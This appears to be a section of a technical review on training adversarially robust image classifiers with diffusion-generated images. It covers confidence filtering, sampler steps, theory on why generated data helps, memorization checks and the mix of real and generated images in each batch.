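Images from a class-conditional model don't need a classifier to label them. During training, the network receives each noisy image together with its class. During generation, it receives the class of the image to produce, and that class serves as the label. Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional EDM, so they could also generate exactly the same number of images for each class.

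These labels are not perfect either, because the generator may produce an image that doesn't look like the requested class. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) uses generated CIFAR-10 images to study whether classifiers leak information about their training data. It discards a class-conditional image if a group of ordinary classifiers gives a class other than the requested one a probability above 90%.

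### Keeping the most confident fifth

For each of their sets of one million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the highest-scoring fifth of each class. For CIFAR-10, they scored the images with an ordinary WRN-28-10 that had 96.15% test accuracy, and kept 100,000 out of 500,000 per class. For CIFAR-100, the scoring classifier was 80.47% accurate, and they kept 10,000 out of 50,000 per class.

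The procedure comes from Carmon and co-authors, who had to find suitable photographs in a collection where most pictures belonged to none of CIFAR-10's classes. With a class-conditional generator, far fewer images need to be filtered out. The filter should still remove malformed and ambiguous images, but it probably also removes good images that are unusual, and difficult images may be especially useful for training a robust classifier.

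How well the filter catches wrong labels depends on how it scores images. For unconditional images, the score was the classifier's highest probability for any class. Wang and colleagues say only that the class-conditional procedure was similar. If it used the same score, an image that EDM generated as a cat but that clearly shows a dog could pass the filter with the label "cat". Scoring each image by the probability of its requested class would avoid this.

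*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* describes a filter that tries to preserve variety. It discards generated images with clearly wrong labels, then divides the real images of each class into 250 clusters and selects generated images in proportion to each cluster's size. It also keeps the real dataset's mixture of easy, ambiguous and difficult images. The goal was to imitate CIFAR-10 closely, which differs somewhat from training a robust classifier, but the method would be a natural alternative to test against the top-20% rule.

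Wang and colleagues did not filter their CIFAR sets larger than one million images, or any of their SVHN and TinyImageNet sets. Comparisons between one million CIFAR images and five million or more therefore change both the size of the set and whether it was filtered. With WRN-28-10 and otherwise identical settings, robust accuracy rose from 63.35% with one million images to 64.05% with five million. This 0.7-point gain understates the value of the extra images if filtering helps, and overstates it if filtering harms variety. The paper does not include a run with one million unfiltered images, which would separate the two effects.

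Both the filtered and unfiltered sets require generating five million images, and keeping them all seems to work slightly better. Dropping the filter is another of the changes behind the rise from 65.54% to 70.69% with WRN-70-16.

Filtering also affects the comparison between DDPM and EDM. Gowal and colleagues balanced their DDPM images by class but did not select them by confidence, although they did select images from two other generators, BigGAN and VDVAE, that way. Selection by confidence therefore gave the set of one million EDM images an advantage, or possibly a handicap, that the DDPM set did not have.

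### How many sampling steps are enough

Using more sampling steps approximates the path from noise to image more accurately but takes longer. Wang and colleagues generated CIFAR-10 images with 5 to 40 Heun steps and trained a WRN-28-10 on one million images from each setting. They computed FID between 50,000 generated images and the original training set.

| Steps | FID, class-conditional | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | FID, unconditional | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
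|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92 | 57.78 | 37.78 | 88.00 | 57.19 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 90.96 | 62.81 | 2.64 | 89.40 | 61.92 |
| 15 | 1.85 | 91.05 | 63.24 | 2.00 | 89.36 | 62.31 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 1.96 | 89.76 | 62.45 |
| 25 | 1.84 | 91.07 | 63.31 | 1.98 | 89.61 | 62.40 |
| 30 | 1.86 | 91.10 | 63.25 | 1.99 | 89.52 | 62.33 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 91.03 | 63.03 | 2.01 | 89.44 | 62.24 |

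Robust accuracy with class-conditional images rises by five points between five and ten steps, and by another half a point between ten and 20. Beyond 20 steps, FID and robust accuracy both get slightly worse, although the differences are close to the variation between runs.

Even the crude five-step images were useful. Without generated images, the same network reached 54.37% at its best point in training, more than three points below the result with an FID of 35.54. (The five-step robust accuracies may be slightly off. They are higher than the paper's PGD-40 figures for the same classifiers, 57.33% and 56.92%, whereas AutoAttack normally finds more errors than PGD-40.)

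The best number of steps depends on the dataset. For CIFAR-100 and SVHN, FID was lowest at 25 steps, at 2.09 and 1.39 respectively. Five steps were far too few for SVHN, giving an FID of 125.8, and ten steps still gave 5.46.

In the table, class-conditional generation at 20 steps gave 0.9 points more robust accuracy and 1.4 points more clean accuracy than unconditional generation. Lower FID cannot fully explain the gain, because class-conditional images from ten steps gave better clean and robust accuracy than unconditional images from 20 steps, despite a higher FID (2.48 compared with 1.96). The most likely reason is better labels, which FID does not measure, and the gain is not far from the half a point expected from Gowal's labelling experiment. The filter may also have contributed, since it chose the unconditional images by the classifier's own pseudo-label.

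With one million images and 400 epochs, WRN-28-10 reached 60.73% using DDPM images in the work of Gowal and colleagues, and 63.35% using class-conditional EDM images in that of Wang and colleagues. Unconditional EDM images, labelled by an ordinary classifier as the DDPM images were, gave 62.45%. About a third of the 2.6-point gain therefore came with class conditioning. The other 1.7 points came from some combination of better images, filtering and different training settings, including the batch size.

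### Changing only the sampler

In the appendix, Wang and colleagues varied the sampler while keeping the diffusion network fixed. They generated three sets of images with an unconditional CIFAR-10 network that Song and co-authors had published in 2021. For the first set they used DDIM, a deterministic sampler that follows Euler's method, with 40 steps. For the second they used 20 Heun steps and EDM's spacing of the noise levels, and for the third they added EDM's noise schedule. Since DDIM runs the network once per step and Heun twice, the three sets took about the same time to generate.

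FID fell from 10.06 with DDIM to 4.03 and then 2.98. Robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then 61.46%, and clean accuracy rose from 86.97% to 88.09%. A better sampler therefore added almost one point of robust accuracy with the same network and without extra compute. EDM's own unconditional network, also with 20 steps, added one more point.

In the unconditional results, the two networks with their various samplers gave FIDs of 37.78, 10.06, 4.03, 2.98, 2.64 and 1.96, and robust accuracy rose with each drop in FID, from 57.19% to 62.45%. The relationship is far from linear. Cutting FID from 37.78 to 10.06 added 3.3 points, while cutting it from 2.98 to 1.96 added a full point. Small differences in FID seem to count for more when FID is already low, which matters for the fitted scaling laws discussed later.

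FID is a much poorer guide to robust accuracy across datasets. Replacing DDPM with EDM lowered FID by about 3.5 on both CIFAR-100 (from 5.58 to 2.09) and SVHN (from 4.89 to 1.39), but it raised robust accuracy far more on CIFAR-100. Labels may account for some of the difference, because class conditioning had few labelling errors to remove on SVHN, where the labelling classifier was already 96.54% accurate.

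The internal design of the diffusion network made no visible difference. Wang and colleagues compared the two designs that Karras and colleagues had trained, VP and VE, which are named after the older diffusion models they are based on. Images from VP and VE had FIDs of 1.82 and 1.83, and classifiers trained on them reached 63.35% and 63.29% robust accuracy.

Heun's method does not always beat DDIM, however. In *Covariance-aware sampling for Diffusion Models* (2026), DDIM gave a lower FID than Heun's method for the same number of network runs on a 373-million-parameter diffusion model for unconditional CIFAR-10 images. Twenty Heun steps are a good setting for EDM, but anyone using another generator would need to repeat the search.

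### Newer generators

Work on robust classifiers has been slow to replace these images. The CIFAR experiments in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* still use the EDM sets that Wang and colleagues released. Only its ImageNet experiments use a newer generator, with four million images from LightningDiT, a diffusion model published in 2025. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) also uses EDM images, training classifiers on the filtered set of one million to handle corrupted images rather than adversarial attacks.

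Reusing the same images allows a fair test of a new classifier or training method, but gains from such work are little evidence of whether a better generator would still help.

*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator that makes an image in a single run of its network and reaches an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. ("Adversarial" here refers to training the generator against a second network, not to attacks on a classifier.) A similar generator for CIFAR-10 could replace EDM's 39 runs with one, although the time saved would depend on the size of the network. It is hard to predict from FID alone whether its images would train an equally robust classifier, because class-conditional EDM images beat unconditional ones that had a lower FID.

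## Why images from a generator trained on the same data can help

A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 is trained only on images that the robust classifier already has. A million generated images therefore add no information about real photographs, however realistic they look, whereas each photograph from 80 Million Tiny Images was a new observation.

Images from a generator trained on the same data add no information, but they can still help because adversarial training leaves much of the useful information in the training set unused, as the large gap in robust accuracy between training and test images shows. Many different classifiers fit the 50,000 training images equally well, and some are much more robust on new images than others. Generated images can steer training towards a more robust one.

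Images from a generator trained on the same data don't always help. In the two-class Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, suppose a learner averages its labelled examples to get an estimate m of the true mean μ, then samples a million new examples from Gaussians centred on m and −m. Averaging the new examples gives m again, with the same error. A better generator would not remove the lower bound on the number of examples needed, which applies to every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator first. Unlabelled examples from the true distribution do help, and in a model of the same kind, *Robust Alignment* (2026) shows that on the order of √d of them can close the gap between ordinary and robust generalization. The gains on CIFAR-10 must therefore depend on something that the Gaussian model lacks.

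### Blurry images sampled from a Gaussian

Even a very crude generator can help a little on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues noted that augmentations such as mixup, which blends two training images into one, had not improved adversarial training more than random flips and crops do. They suspected that the altered images were too similar to the originals, and proposed that extra images need to be varied and complement the training set without duplicating it.

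To test this, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class. They used principal component analysis to reduce each of the class's 5,000 training images to 200 coordinates, and computed the mean and covariance of those coordinates. They sampled 100,000 points from each Gaussian and converted them back into images. The resulting million images are extremely blurry, with an FID of 117.62. A WRN-28-10 trained with these images making up 20% of each batch reached 55.37% robust accuracy, 0.93 points more than the same network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

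That is the best result from several mixing proportions, and robust accuracy in ten runs without generated images varied by about 0.39 points, so chance could account for part of the gain. The experiment is still informative because the generator uses only a mean and a covariance for each class, which contain much less information than the images they summarise. The blurry images may help by making the real ones harder to memorise. But DDPM images added 6.29 points to the same network, so realism also matters.

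### Conditions under which generated images are enough

Gowal and colleagues also worked out when a classifier trained only on generated images would be as robust as one trained on the true distribution. The ideal classifier f minimises

E over x from D of max over δ in S of [ f(x + δ) ≠ f\*(x) ]

where D is the true distribution of images, f\* gives the true labels, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and the bracket equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Training on generated images replaces D with the generator's distribution D̂, and f\* with f_NR, the ordinary classifier that labels the images. Let μ(W) and μ̂(W) be the probabilities that a real or a generated image falls in a set W, and call an image realistic if D can produce it. There are four conditions:

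- accurate labels: f_NR(x) = f\*(x) for every realistic image x;
- matching distributions: μ̂(W) = μ(W) for every measurable set W of realistic images;
- no sampled adversarial examples: μ̂(A) = 0, where A contains every image x + δ with x realistic, δ in S and f_NR(x + δ) ≠ f_NR(x);
- coverage: μ̂(W) > 0 for every open set W of realistic images.

The condition on adversarial examples rules out contradictory training labels. Suppose the generator produces an image within 8 levels of a real image of a ship, and the labelling classifier mistakes it for a truck. The image would then be labelled "truck" in training, although a robust classifier must label it "ship". Random sampling should seldom produce such an image, because even strong attacks that can only query a classifier need thousands of attempts to find an adversarial example.

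If generated images have accurate labels and follow the same distribution as real images, they are sufficient for training a classifier of any capacity, because the training objective is then the same for both.

The other proposition doesn't require the distributions to match. Accurate labels, coverage and the absence of sampled adversarial examples are then sufficient, but only if the classifier has unlimited capacity. Gowal and colleagues assume that no two realistic images within one perturbation of each other have different true labels. The training labels therefore don't conflict, and an unlimited classifier can reduce its loss on generated images to zero. Because the generated images cover every region of realistic images, its loss on real images must also be zero. A network with limited capacity may use much of it on unrealistic images, so it needs a better generator.

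Both propositions concern an unlimited supply of generated images. Neither explains the hard part of the puzzle, which is how a generator trained on only 50,000 photographs could match or cover the true distribution. The second proposition doesn't strictly explain the blurry images either, although Gowal and colleagues use it that way. Apart from some clipping of pixel values, the blurry images of each class lie in a 200-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space. Real photographs generally lie outside that slice, so the blurry images don't cover the true distribution.

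Gowal and colleagues found some support for the theory in an experiment where the "true" distribution was known, because they treated images from BigGAN as the real ones. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. The researchers trained classifiers on 99% blurry Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images, gradually increasing the number of classes in the BigGAN portion from zero to ten. Robust accuracy on new BigGAN images rose as classes were added, and larger networks benefited more. With all ten classes, WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of ResNet-18, as expected if capacity can compensate for a poor generator. However, the test was rather easy, since BigGAN images are evidently much simpler than photographs. A WRN-28-10 trained on them reached about 95% robust accuracy on new ones.

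### A bound on how well robustness transfers

A generator will never match the true distribution exactly, so it is useful to know how much robustness an imperfect one can cost. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, derived a bound on this loss. They measure the robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D by the average distance from an image to its nearest error:

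Rob(h, D) = E over (x, y) from D of min { d(x, x′) : h(x′) ≠ y }

The difference between the real distribution D and the generated distribution D̃ is the conditional Wasserstein distance, cwd. For each class, pair real images with generated images of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Averaging these distances over the classes gives cwd(D, D̃). For every classifier h,

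| Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, D̃) | ≤ cwd(D, D̃)

The proof starts with a real image x and its generated partner x″, which have the same label y. Let x′ be the nearest image to x″ that the classifier doesn't label y. Because x also has label y, x′ is an error for x too, and its distance from x is at most d(x, x″) + d(x″, x′). Averaging over all pairs gives one direction of the inequality, and swapping the two distributions gives the other.

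Robustness on real images is therefore at least the robustness on the generated training images, minus a penalty for generalizing to new generated images, minus cwd. This helps explain why generated images can work better than real ones. With 50,000 real images, the training and test images come from the same distribution, but the generalization penalty is large. Using millions of generated images greatly reduces the penalty but introduces a difference in distribution, a tradeoff that is worthwhile if the generator is good.

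Gowal and colleagues measured something close to this trade. A WRN-28-10 trained on one million DDPM images, with no real ones, reached 58.43% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's test set, 5.74 points below its robust accuracy on new DDPM images. With BigGAN images, the gap was 51.61 points and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.34%, below the 54.44% from real images alone. Sehwag and colleagues found a similar pattern with ResNet-18 and seven generators. One million DDPM images gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% from CIFAR-10's own images. The other six generators, all GANs, gave between 32.4% and 45.0%, so a large supply of images is not enough.

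The bound assumes that real and generated images have the same class proportions and that the generated labels are correct. It also concerns the average distance to the nearest error rather than robust accuracy. A classifier whose nearest errors are all 8/255 away has the same average as one that misclassifies half its images without an attack and has nearest errors 16/255 away for the rest. For any classifier, some generated distribution makes the two sides of the inequality equal, so no smaller bound holds in every case. Sehwag and colleagues could not compute cwd for photographs, and checked the inequality on ten classes of 128-dimensional Gaussian data instead.

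Adding real images lowers the maximum loss from the change of distribution to (1 − p) · cwd, where p is the share of the training distribution that is real.

### Differences that small perturbations erase

Diffusion images are far from real images by one common measure, total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images, and it reaches 1 when they don't overlap. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-110 to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from EDM images, and it was right more than 98% of the time. This implies a total variation distance of at least 0.96 between the two distributions. Sehwag and colleagues got about the same accuracy with a ResNet-18 on DDPM images.

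Total variation counts every detectable difference, however faint. For robustness, a better test is whether the difference survives a perturbation. Sehwag and colleagues therefore trained discriminators on attacked images. Let A(ε) be the accuracy of the best discriminator when an attacker may perturb every image by up to ε. Their measure is the area by which this accuracy exceeds guessing:

ARC = ∫ ( A(ε) − ½ ) dε, for ε from 0 upwards

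A low ARC means that small perturbations are enough to make real and generated images indistinguishable. DDPM scored 0.06, StyleGAN 0.32 and the other five GANs between 1.09 and 1.55. Ranking the generators by ARC gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the robust accuracy of classifiers trained on their images. But FID ranked StyleGAN above DDPM, and two of the worst generators above two better ones.

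Seven generators are a small sample, and a low ARC doesn't guarantee a low cwd, because Sehwag and colleagues proved only that cwd is at least four times ARC. But the result suggests why diffusion images suit adversarial training so well. The details that distinguish them from real images are mostly fine patterns that an attacker could overwrite. Adversarial training discourages a classifier from relying on such patterns, so it should matter less if the generator gets them slightly wrong.

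The discriminator can also score individual images. When Sehwag and colleagues sorted six million DDPM images into ten groups by this score, training on the group closest to real images raised robust accuracy by as much as four points over training on the furthest group. Selecting the best ten million out of 15 million images added only 0.1 points for ResNet-18 and 0.3 for WRN-34-10 under the ℓ∞ threat model, apparently because most DDPM images are already good enough.

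### Whether the generator copies its training images

Because FID does not penalise copying, Gowal and colleagues checked for it directly by comparing 10,000 images from each generator with 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They passed the images through the Inception network and kept 100 principal components of its features. For each generated image, they recorded whether its nearest neighbour was a training image, a test image or another image from the same generator. With a perfect generator, each category would contain one third of the generated images.

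They also measured coverage, the share of test images that are the closest test image to at least one generated image. Real training images cover 52.27% of the test set. In the table, robust accuracy is for WRN-28-10 trained with one million generated images. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, a type of generator that decodes images from random codes.

| Source of images | Nearest to training (%) | Nearest to test (%) | Nearest to same source (%) | Test set covered (%) | Robust (%) |
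|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.34 | 3.91 | 5.75 | 45.61 | not given |
| Gaussian fit | 0.13 | 0.22 | 99.65 | 12.24 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 11.97 | 12.14 | 75.89 | 33.76 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 14.97 | 14.81 | 70.22 | 39.06 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13 | 27.22 | 44.65 | 48.29 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 29.29 | 29.17 | 41.54 | 49.10 | 60.73 |

Mixup images are very close to the training set, while a DDPM image's nearest neighbor is as likely to be a test image, which the generator never saw, as a training image. Generators whose images cover the test set better also give higher robust accuracy. Not copying the training data is only part of what makes an image useful, since the Gaussian images are not copies either, but nearly all of them are closer to one another than to any photograph.

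The evidence against memorization is less clear with a different set of features. When Gowal and colleagues repeated the test with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity based on another network, 31.20% of DDPM images were nearest to a training image and 26.39% to a test image. BigGAN and VDVAE images were also nearest to training images more often than to test images, in similar proportion. The difference may therefore arise because trained generators tend to produce images slightly closer to their training data, or because the two samples of photographs differ by chance. The test would also miss most exact copies, because it includes only 10,000 of the 50,000 images the DDPM was trained on.

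The robust accuracies are better evidence that most DDPM images aren't copies of CIFAR-10 images. If they were, training on them alone should work about as well as training on CIFAR-10, or worse. In the ResNet-18 experiment, robust accuracy was 4.4 points higher with the DDPM images. The generator may still have memorized some of its training images.

### Assumptions built into the generator

It is actually surprising that a diffusion model generates new images at all. Its training loss is the squared error of its estimate of the clean image, and for a finite training set the best possible estimate has an exact formula. In EDM's notation, with training images x₁, x₂ and so on,

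D(x; σ) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ² )

This is a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to x. As σ approaches zero, almost all the weight goes to the single nearest training image. A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore reproduce only training images.

The generator produces new images because real networks don't reach that minimum. A diffusion network has to denoise every image at every noise level with one set of weights, and its convolutions apply the same filters across the whole picture. Such a network can learn general regularities, such as how edges continue and which textures occur together, more easily than it can store 50,000 separate pictures. These regularities are in effect assumptions about images. If they are good, the generator fills the gaps between training images with plausible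 new images, which the robust classifier then learns from.

The comparison of seven generators fits this account. All of them learned from the same 50,000 images, yet robust accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 53.1%, so the difference must lie in the models and their training. The comparison doesn't show which assumptions matter. Convolutions alone can't explain the benefit, because the robust classifiers use them too. The denoising task is a more likely explanation, but testing it would require an experiment that changes the task and keeps the network and data the same.

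### Ordinary training as a comparison

If generated images help by compensating for inefficient learning, they should help less where learning is efficient. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained four types of ordinary classifier on six datasets, adding images from four generators trained only on the same data. Accuracy rose in some combinations and fell in others. On the CIFAR datasets, the most accurate type of classifier gained the least. On five of the six datasets, generators whose images were easier to distinguish from real ones tended to help less.

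Their theory includes a simple upper limit. With R for a classifier's error on the true distribution,

R(real only) − R(real and generated) ≤ R(real only) − R(best possible classifier of this type)

By definition, extra data can't raise a classifier's accuracy by more than its current error, and the same limit applies to robust error. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 96% accuracy can gain at most four points, while an adversarially trained one with 54% robust accuracy may have much more room to improve. Kua and Song found that traditional augmentation with the same number of training steps achieved most of the largest gains, which is a reason to compare generated images with alternatives that take less compute, as well as with no extra images.

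Wang, Zhang and colleagues found more consistent benefits in ordinary training, and estimated how many EDM images it takes to match a given number of real ones. According to their fitted formula, when training starts with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding about 6,700 generated images helps as much as adding 5,000 real ones, but it takes about 176,000 generated images to match 20,000 real ones. The generator therefore provides something the classifier doesn't learn by itself, but with rapidly diminishing returns.

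### Later theory

Statistical analyses of adversarial training agree with the main experimental results. *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) analysed training on generated images with pseudo-labels. It found that a good generator helps greatly when the attack is strong. A poor one still helps somewhat, as the blurry Gaussian images did. *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extended the analysis to two-layer neural networks, which are still far simpler than a WideResNet.

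*Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) bounds the ordinary (non-adversarial) error of a classifier trained on real and synthetic images. The bound is lower if the classifier makes similar predictions for real and synthetic images, and if its predictions change little near each image. Adversarial training directly encourages this local stability, although over a much smaller neighbourhood.

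*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) poses the most serious challenge, though it studies ordinary classifiers with two classes and correct labels. If the generator covers the real distribution and doesn't make any realistic image too rare, the usual learning guarantees carry over to real data. If it misses part of the real distribution, a flexible enough classifier can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and almost always wrong on the missing part, even when the Wasserstein distance between the distributions is tiny. More capacity makes the worst case worse, so the claim that capacity can compensate for a poor generator depends entirely on coverage, which is very difficult to verify. Odunlami and colleagues constructed such a classifier for synthetic counterparts of ImageNet photographs. Its error was 99.25% on real images and at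 most 0.5% on synthetic ones. They had to construct it deliberately, though, and in classifiers trained normally the two error rates rose and fell together.

Both this result and the bound of Sehwag and colleagues, where a small Wasserstein distance is sufficient, are correct, although they seem to conflict. The constructed classifier has to change its prediction between a generated image and a real one very close to it, so it has almost no robustness on generated images to transfer to real ones. Adversarial training penalises such nearby changes in prediction, so generated images may be safer for adversarial training than for ordinary training.

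Odunlami and colleagues also recovered a guarantee by limiting how quickly the classifier's output and the true label probabilities can change from one image to another. The guarantee depends on how many real images are close enough to a synthetic one. On CIFAR-10 that distance is small, because adversarial training requires stability only within 8 levels per pixel value, and two photographs of different ships usually differ by far more than that somewhere in the picture.

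## Share of real and generated images in each batch

Most recipes mix generated images with the original photographs, because real images limit the damage from an imperfect generator. The proportion has a large effect only when the generator is poor.

### The mixed objective

Gowal and colleagues put the proportion into the training objective as a weight α between 0 and 1:

min over θ of α · E over (x, y) in D_train of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + (1 − α) · E over x from D̂ of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, f_NR(x)) ]

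Here D_train is the original training set, D̂ is the generator's distribution, and f_NR is the ordinary classifier that labels the generated images. With a class-conditional generator, the requested class replaces f_NR(x). The attack and the loss are the same for real and generated images. Gowal and colleagues write L as cross-entropy, although they used TRADES in nearly all their experiments. Setting α to 1 gives adversarial training on real images alone, and setting it to 0 leaves only generated images.

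The training program fills a fixed share α of every batch with real images and averages the loss over the whole batch, so the real images' average loss gets weight α and the generated images' gets 1 − α. If the program instead drew batches at random from a pool of all the images, the real share would depend on the size of each set. With 50,000 real images and one million generated ones, under 5% of an average batch would be real, and with 50 million generated ones, about 0.1% would be.

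A fixed share therefore gives each real image much more influence than each generated one. A real image counts for about 8.6 times as much as a generated one at α = 0.3 with one million generated images, and 250 times as much at α = 0.2 with 50 million.

Changing α requires no extra computation, because an epoch contains 50,000 images whatever the mix. But each generated image in a batch replaces a real one.

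### What a ratio of 0.3 means

Wang and colleagues use α for the fraction of each batch that is real, so α = 0.3 means 30% real images and 70% generated ones. They call α the "original-to-generated ratio", but a literal ratio of 0.3 would be three real images for every ten generated ones, or 23% real. Other papers give the generated share or a ratio such as 1:7, so it is easy to copy the wrong number from one recipe into another.

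With a real-image share of 0.3, a batch of 512 contains about 154 real images and 358 generated ones. A CIFAR epoch contains 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images. Over 400 epochs, the program draws six million real images from a set of 50,000, so each real image appears about 120 times, compared with 400 times in training on real images alone. Each time, the program crops and flips the image at random and computes a new attack on it, so the repeats differ.

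Real images still repeat many times in the longest runs. Wang and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 classifier for 2,000 epochs with 20% real images in each batch, so each real image appeared about 400 times, as often as in 400 epochs without generated images.

### Five generators, five sweeps

Gowal and colleagues varied the share of real images in each batch from 0% to 100% for each of five generators. They used one million images from each generator and trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with batches of 1,024. The best share differed between generators. At its best share, each generator improved on the 54.44% robust accuracy achieved by training on real images alone, but only StyleGAN2 and DDPM improved on it by a large margin.

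The blurry images from the Gaussian fit worked best when 80% of the batch was real. Any real share from 50% to 90% gave some improvement, but robust accuracy dropped once the blurry images made up more than half of the batch. Gowal and colleagues had expected this drop for a network of limited capacity.

Training on DDPM images alone gave 58.43% robust accuracy, four points more than training on real images alone. Mixing in real images at the best share raised accuracy to 60.73%, which is 6.3 points above real images alone.

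The mix of real and generated images that gives the highest robust accuracy may not give the highest clean accuracy, so a researcher who cares about both needs to check both when choosing α. StyleGAN2 images raised clean accuracy by up to 3.45 points, compared with 2.05 for DDPM and 1.27 for BigGAN, although DDPM gave the best robust accuracy. VDVAE images slightly improved robust accuracy but did not improve clean accuracy.

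In similar sweeps on other datasets, mixing real and DDPM images also gave higher robust accuracy than using real images alone. The best mix added 2.48 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.07 points on SVHN.

### 20% or 30% real with EDM images

With one million EDM images, Wang and colleagues found that a real share of 30% gave the best clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They switched to 20% for larger generated sets, based on three pairs of WRN-28-10 runs with five million images:

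| Batch size | Epochs | Clean, 20% real (%) | Clean, 30% real (%) | Robust, 20% real (%) | Robust, 30% real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 400 | 91.15 | 91.07 | 64.25 | 64.05 |
| 1,024 | 800 | 91.87 | 91.72 | 65.53 | 65.40 |
| 2,048 | 1,600 | 92.16 | 91.88 | 66.34 | 66.29 |

The results at 20% are higher in every row, and Wang and colleagues describe them as consistently better, but the gaps in robust accuracy are only 0.20, 0.13 and 0.05 points, or 20, 13 and 5 of the 10,000 test images. In the configuration they repeated, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points between runs. If it varies as much here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, so even the largest gap could easily be chance. On the same assumption, the average gap of about 0.13 points has a standard error of about 0.10.

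The gap in robust accuracy also shrinks as batches grow and training gets longer, while the gap in clean accuracy grows from 0.08 to 0.28 points. Three pairs are too few to establish either trend. Shares of 20% and 30% probably work about equally well with EDM images on CIFAR-10. Using extra compute to train for longer would probably help more than using it to tune the share between these values.

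This also helps when comparing earlier results. The share of real images also changed when Wang and colleagues went from one million to 50 million images, but it probably contributed very little to the improvement.

In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) also settled on 30% real images for certified training, which produces classifiers with a mathematical guarantee that some of their predictions will not change under any allowed perturbation. When they varied the share of generated images, clean accuracy levelled off once 60% of the batch was generated, and certified accuracy levelled off once 70% was.

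### Shares used on other datasets

The table lists the real shares that these groups used. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues used the same values.

| Work | Dataset | Generator | Generated images | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian fit | 1 million | 80% |
| Gowal and colleagues | SVHN | DDPM | 1 million | 40% |
| Gowal and colleagues | TinyImageNet | DDPM trained on ImageNet | 1 million | 30% |
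| Gowal and colleagues | ImageNet | DDPM | 5 million | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | EDM | 1 million | 30% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | EDM | more than 1 million | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | SVHN | EDM | 1 million or 50 million | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | EDM trained on TinyImageNet | 1 million | 40% |
| Wang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | EDM trained on ImageNet | 1 million | 20% |
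| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | EDM, PFGM++ and Discriminator Guidance | 300 million | 12.5% |

On TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues used 40% real images with an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet's 100,000 training images, and 20% with one trained on the much larger ImageNet. On SVHN, the share of real images fell from 40% with DDPM to 20% with EDM. Both changes suggest that a better generator reduces the share of real images needed, but Wang and colleagues published a full sweep of the share only for CIFAR-10, so their values for the other datasets may not be the best ones.

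The 12.5% in the last row means one real image for every seven generated ones. Bartoldson and colleagues used this mix in most of their best runs, including the 73.71% record, because their experiments had shown that better training data gives better robustness and real images are the best data available. The record run processed 500 million images, so each real CIFAR-10 image appeared about 1,250 times, while no generated image appeared more than about twice. In 2025, Wu and colleagues used a slightly smaller share of real images, one in ten, to train their ViT-B/2.

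### Training on generated images only

Images from generators other than DDPM can also work better alone than CIFAR-10's own images. Wang and colleagues found this with one million EDM images. Altstidl and colleagues tested two types of certifiable network, and both had higher clean and certified accuracy when trained only on generated images than when trained only on real ones.

The strongest result is from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained a classifier only on generated images and used each image once. It reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy, compared with 70.69% and 93.25% for the best classifier of Wang and colleagues, whose training batches were 20% real images. A classifier can therefore reach very high robustness without training on any real images.

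This does not show that the real images had become useless. Bartoldson and colleagues also chose their network sizes and training settings more efficiently than Wang and colleagues, which could easily have offset a loss of about a point from dropping the real images. Measuring that loss would take two runs that differ only in the share of real images. The same comparison would be needed to attribute the generated-only score's two-point shortfall from the 73.71% record to the lack of real images.

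Training on "generated only" batches still depends on real images, because the generator was trained on the real training set. Wang and colleagues also set aside 1,024 real training images to pick the best version of the classifier during training.

Bartoldson and colleagues left real images out of the many smaller runs they used for their scaling laws because they wanted to measure the effects of image quality and of each additional distinct image. Constantly repeating a small set of real images would have made both effects harder to measure.

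### Why a better generator needs fewer real images

The real images come directly from the target distribution, and people labelled them, but there are only 50,000. The generated images are far more varied, but some look wrong, some have the wrong label, and some kinds of photograph may be missing. Gowal and colleagues describe choosing α as a trade-off between realism and complementarity, meaning how much the training images add to the original set.

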